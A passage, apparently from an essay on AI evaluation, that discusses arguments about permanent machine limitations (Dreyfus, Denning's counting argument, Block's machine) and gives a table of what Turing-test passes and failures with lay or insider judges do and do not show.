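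An example from 2024 cannot show that a weakness is permanent. Rapaport recalls that Hubert Dreyfus listed abilities that computers lacked, and that computers later acquired some of them. Rapaport presents his own list as research goals, not as things that machines will never do. The dispute over whether models improve only by reading new answers matters partly because the explanation of a weakness affects how long we should expect it to last.

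A claim that no model will ever be able to do something needs an argument about all possible models. The computer scientist Peter Denning has offered one, which Rapaport discusses. Mathematicians can assign a different whole number to every possible program, but there are too many functions (rules that give an output for every input) to do the same for them, so most functions have no program that computes them. Denning thinks human interaction involves more functions than language models could handle. Rapaport replies that without a proof about a particular ability, whether a machine can have it is a question for experiment.

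Block's machine suggests another objection to Denning's counting argument. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, so a program with a sensible reply for each exists mathematically, even though nobody could build it. The counting argument can't rule out a much smaller program that does as well.

### What each result supports

The table covers tests in which researchers ran enough games to distinguish the result from chance and the judges could tell a crude program such as ELIZA from a person. A model also fails on content if its answers are too good for the person it is imitating.

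| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with lay judges | With this prompt, the model can stand in for a stranger in conversations of this kind and length | Whether it thinks, whether experts would notice it, and whether it could do the stranger's job | Use the same model and prompt with expert judges who ask unfamiliar questions |
| Pass with insiders | The model can talk like a member of the group about the subjects these judges raised | Whether it can do what members do, and whether other members would accept it | Ask other insiders to question it, and give it some of the group's work |
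| Fail on style | The model's writing differs from that of the people it was compared with | Whether it lacks any knowledge or reasoning ability | Change the prompt and use new judges |
| Fail on content | The model gave at least one answer that a genuine respondent would be unlikely to give | How often this happens, why, and whether newer models do it too | Repeat and reword the question, ask for the missing fact separately, and try other models |
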